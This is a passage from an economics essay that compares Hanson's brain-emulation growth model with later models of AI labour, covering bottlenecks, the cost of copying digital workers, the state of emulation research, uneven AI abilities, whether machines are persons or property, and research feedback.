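Some historical evidence supports the idea of bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and physical limits cap their efficiency. People also still have to decide which matrix is worth inverting, for example, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only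 when machines can do the vast majority of essential tasks, so the largest gains will come late.

Economists disagree about which tasks will limit growth. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, physical work limits research, and faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the scarce task will be checking AI systems' work, because unchecked work may only look useful.

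Restrepo expects machines to eventually take over all bottleneck work, which he defines as work that must expand as the economy grows or else become more valuable without limit. He calls all other work supplementary. People could go on doing supplementary work without slowing growth, but their wages would be no higher than the cost of automating it. He suggests that hospitality and the arts may turn out to be supplementary.

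By this definition, the human services in Hanson's variant are a bottleneck, since their price rises as fast as output. Hanson and Restrepo therefore disagree about what customers will accept. Hanson supposes that some will always insist on a person, while Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He questions whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs" that society might reserve for people, such as those of priests and judges. They find, much as Hanson did, that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. None of these models can be used to determine how strong the preference for human workers would be.

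### How fast digital workers could multiply

After machines take over in Hanson's model, machine labour grows 80% a year, mainly because each machine worker keeps getting cheaper. Later arguments rely less on falling prices. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that AI workers could restore the old feedback loop between output, population and ideas. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, he tentatively estimated a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

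Erdil and Besiroglu cite Hanson's growth figures but make their own case. In their model with constant hardware prices, and with labour's share at 70%, the economy grows more than 30% a year if

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the fraction of output that people save. If they save 10%, a worker can cost at most about $5,600, and if they save 40%, about $40,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of $15,000 per worker depends on how much computing a brain does. If a brain does ten times as much as they assumed, a worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produce. At the rate hardware was improving when they wrote, prices would take about eight years to make up that difference.

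Chip production already gives some idea of how fast machine labour could grow. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as capable and efficient as a brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, slightly faster than machine labour grows in Hanson's model. At the same pace, the capacity would match the American workforce of 165 million in a little over three years.

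This does not mean that the economy has entered the fast-growing phase of Hanson's model, because chip capacity has grown partly through companies spending more on chips. American spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2% of the economy, so it has room to rise, but it cannot grow faster than output forever. Eventually, computing capacity can grow only as fast as economic growth and falling hardware prices allow, as in Hanson's model.

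Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the objection that more workers do not necessarily make each person richer. If the population doubles, output may double too, but the additional people consume the additional output. Machine workers need only their upkeep, so measured growth would explode only if each human consumed enormously more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that many people would do so if they could. With enough resources, raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over, even without new kinds of products. They still expect explosive growth to be considerably harder to achieve if AI cannot also speed up research.

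## Assumptions that later growth models dropped

### Emulation before other AI

Hanson expected brain emulation to come first mainly because engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he expected computers and scans to be good enough within a few decades, but thought accurate models of neurons might take longer. Designing a mind seemed likely to take even longer. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees intelligence as a large collection of fairly specific tools, which engineers would have to accumulate gradually.

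Training on data, like brain emulation, lets engineers build a capable system, such as a language model, without knowing how the finished system works. Training has advanced much faster than emulation.

Emulation research has also made progress, but mostly on very small brains. This table combines findings from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) and *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons).

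| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, down to single connections | Most advanced simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | All | Basic movements |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | All | Feeding, grooming, walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | Every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

Fudan University's 2024 simulation of the human brain used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of real speed. Its wiring came from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and it had only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real brain.

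Fly simulations rest on much better data. Xu Yue (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* on a virtual fly whose 96 leg muscles are linked to the neurons that control them. When it turned, some of its simulated neurons behaved much like those of a living fly. Another virtual fly, from the company Eon Systems, walks and grooms but cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

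None of this is a faithful copy of a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, so modellers have to guess or fit those values. Lifelike movement is also poor evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The result walked very realistically, although no such animal exists.

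The inability to learn matters most for the economics. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an emulation whose connections never change might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Even the short-lived copies in *The Age of Em* work for about an hour. To model learning, researchers need to know how connections change over hours and days, but the scans that show connections in enough detail destroy the brain. Hanson was right that models of neurons would take longest, but he was probably too optimistic in 2008 when he saw no reason to expect the remaining models to be harder to build than the existing ones.

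Schons expects a human emulation within a few decades but not within a few years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Mapping is getting much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, but Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million.

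An em would also be expensive to run. The LessWrong post estimates that one em at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because it has to keep the state of every connection in memory. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million. In the earlier example from Hanson's growth model, a machine that replaces a $60,000 worker pays for itself only once its price drops to about $151,000. If hardware prices halve every two years, an em would take another 24 years to reach that price.

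The forecast that brain emulations would arrive before engineered AI has almost certainly failed, since AI already does paid work in many occupations and a human emulation remains decades away. The growth models still apply because they work equally well with engineered AI, but the account of clans, cities and retirement in *The Age of Em* depends on the workers being emulations.

Hanson has argued that ems could still matter if they came second. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, evidently written before chatbots became widespread, he argued that people lose jobs to software partly because brains are stuck on hardware that hardly improves. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could win back many of those jobs. He put the chance that his book would be a useful guide at 80%, far above the minimum of 5% or 10% he had given in the book. But ems would not necessarily cost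 the same as other software. At $600 million each, they could win jobs back only if AI remained unable to do those jobs until hardware became thousands of times cheaper.

Since language models spread, Hanson has been less definite about how an AI-dominated economy would arise. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition to one within the next few centuries, perhaps through emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms". His interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes a segment on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years.

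### Similar ability in every job

Hanson's most sudden transition depends on machines being about as good as people at nearly everything, as brain emulations would be. Current AI is much more uneven, and can be reliable at one part of a job while usually failing at another.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system succeeds at 80% of a software engineer's monitoring tasks but only 25% of the coding tasks. Each task takes a person three hours and costs $300. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs $50, and a person redoes the work if the attempt fails. If p is the chance of success, the average cost is

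20 + 50 + (1 − p) × 300

For monitoring, this comes to $130, less than half the cost of using a person from the start. For coding, it comes to $295, which saves almost nothing. Free computing would lower these figures only to $110 and $275, because most of the cost of the harder task is human time. Trying again helps if failures are random, but not if the system lacks the ability. In Hanson's model of many jobs, enough cheap machines can replace a person in any job. Machines like these can't replace people in some jobs until the software improves, however cheap the chips are.

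Uneven abilities therefore make the transition more gradual. In the earlier four-year example, a wider range of human advantage lengthened the transition to about ten years and let wages rise in the meantime. Hanson similarly argued in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that ems would displace most people over a short period, while other software would improve gradually.

Sudden losses can still hit particular occupations. Restrepo compares two ways the change could unfold:

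- If computing is scarce, employers automate a task only when they have enough computing to make it worthwhile. Within an occupation, they start with the tasks that need the least. Wages then move smoothly, and total wages rise throughout.
- If computing is plentiful, employers automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Pay can then jump up or down even before the abrupt drop that comes when an occupation loses its last task.

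In the second case, people who do work that machines cannot yet do may earn a large premium for a while. Once AI does the monitoring, the engineer in the example could spend more time coding, perhaps for higher pay, but this would be at risk when AI gets good at coding too.

Present AI contradicts the assumption that the first widely used machine workers would be good at everything people do. Many later models drop the idea that most jobs will be automated at about the same time, but they often still assume that machines will eventually be that capable.

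### Persons or property

In Hanson's growth model, output grows at the same rate whether machine workers are owned or free. But he counted machine workers as part of the population, so he concluded that consumption per intelligent being would fall rapidly. Later growth models treat machine workers as capital that people own.

This choice greatly affects the results. In the earlier example of unlimited copying, there were 9.9 copies for every human worker, and each copy earned only its running cost of $10,000 a year.

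| | Before copying | After, copies counted as people | After, copies counted as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population per human worker | 1 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Income per head | $240,000 | $40,000 | $337,000 |
| Labour's share of income | 25% | 25% | 3% |
| Wage | $60,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The last two columns describe the same economy. Income per head falls sixfold if the copies count as people, but rises 40% if they count as capital and their pay is treated as a running cost, like any other machine's. The same choice explains why models appear to disagree about labour's share of income. The share stays constant in Hanson's simplest model, which counts machine labour as labour, but falls towards zero in models that give the machines' earnings to their owners.

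The wage is the same in both columns, so Hanson's link between wages and machine costs does not depend on whether machines are persons.

In a 2012 talk, Hanson separated the results that apply to any robot that can be copied from those that require emulated people. The first group includes cheap training, falling wages and a rapidly growing number of workers. The second includes friendships, personalities, and the selection of unusually capable and hard-working people. Caplan thought the book gave too much weight to the second group. He wrote for Econlib (2016) that if Hanson were really agnostic about whether ems were human, about half the book would have been about biological humans, instead of roughly 2%.

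The later models drop the selection of values because an owner does not need a machine's consent. In the em economy, minds willing to live cheaply multiplied because others refused the work. Owners of AI systems would still copy whichever systems earned the most, but they would choose based on performance and cost, regardless of whether a system considered its life worth living. The later models also drop loans to copies and savings for their retirement.

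If machines are only property, redistribution is also simpler, because Hanson's dispute with Hughes over who counts as poor does not arise. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely.

Economists set this assumption aside for convenience. Their models do not test whether a machine has interests of its own, and economists can predict output or human wages without knowing. They would need to know, however, to say whether the economy in the table had made its members richer or poorer.

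### Fixed prices and instant building

The fixed fall in computer prices, instant building and lack of wear in Hanson's main model matter to very different degrees.

Wear is the least important. If machines wear out at a rate δ, their earnings have to cover this as well as interest and the falling price:

Y_M = (I + p + δ) · P

At 5% interest and 20% wear a year, a machine's price has to fall to about $100,000, instead of $151,000, before it replaces a $60,000 worker, which delays the switch by about 14 months. Long-run growth does not change, because investors in the model save enough to replace what wears out. In models where people save a fixed fraction of output, replacement uses up part of that saving, so growth is slower.

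Building time matters more. Many later models keep track of how much output people invest, since an economy cannot use machines that nobody has paid for. Suppose machines do all the work, people reinvest a fixed fraction of output, and each machine takes T years to build. This year's new machines then depend on what the economy could afford T years ago, when it was smaller. If it would grow at a rate x with instant building, it actually grows at the rate g that satisfies

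g = x · e^(−gT)

| Doubling time with instant building | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 7.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 18 months | 26 months | 31 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |

Economists can reasonably ignore construction delays in an economy that grows a few per cent a year. These delays would moderately lengthen an 18-month doubling time, and they rule out the one-month doubling time in *The Age of Em* unless builders can finish chip factories and power stations in weeks.

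In Hanson's own growth model, however, even a two-year delay would leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. Computers would keep getting cheaper at the same rate, so machine labour would reach the same growth rate from a lower starting point. This result depends on the fixed price trend, which is the hardest of the three simplifications to defend. Computers have become cheaper because people invested in better chips and factories. If machines can do any job, they can do that research too. In Hanson's main example, machine labour grows 80% a year, yet the additional workers don't make computers improve any faster. Hanson knew this and kept the trend fixed to avoid exaggerating growth.

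Restrepo lets research respond. In his extended model, computers do scientific work as well as production, and technology Z improves according to

growth of Z = Z^(−β) · G

G is the amount of research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, a doubling of technology means that the same growth rate requires eight times as much research. In the long run, output grows at

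(1 + 1/β) × growth of computing

If computing grows 30% a year and β is 3, output grows 40% a year, with 10 percentage points coming from better technology. An economy that valued the future as much as the present would devote a quarter of its computing to research. Automating research makes growth faster, but growth does not explode, because ideas keep getting harder to find. In Hanson's learning-by-doing variation, by contrast, growth accelerated without limit after machines took over about 1% of output.

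Restrepo still relies partly on an outside trend. Research in his model raises the productivity of the whole economy, but he assumes the 30% growth in computing instead of deriving it from investment in chips. Hanson similarly assumed a path for the price of computing. Neither model can therefore predict how much faster computing would grow once machines designed the chips and built the factories.
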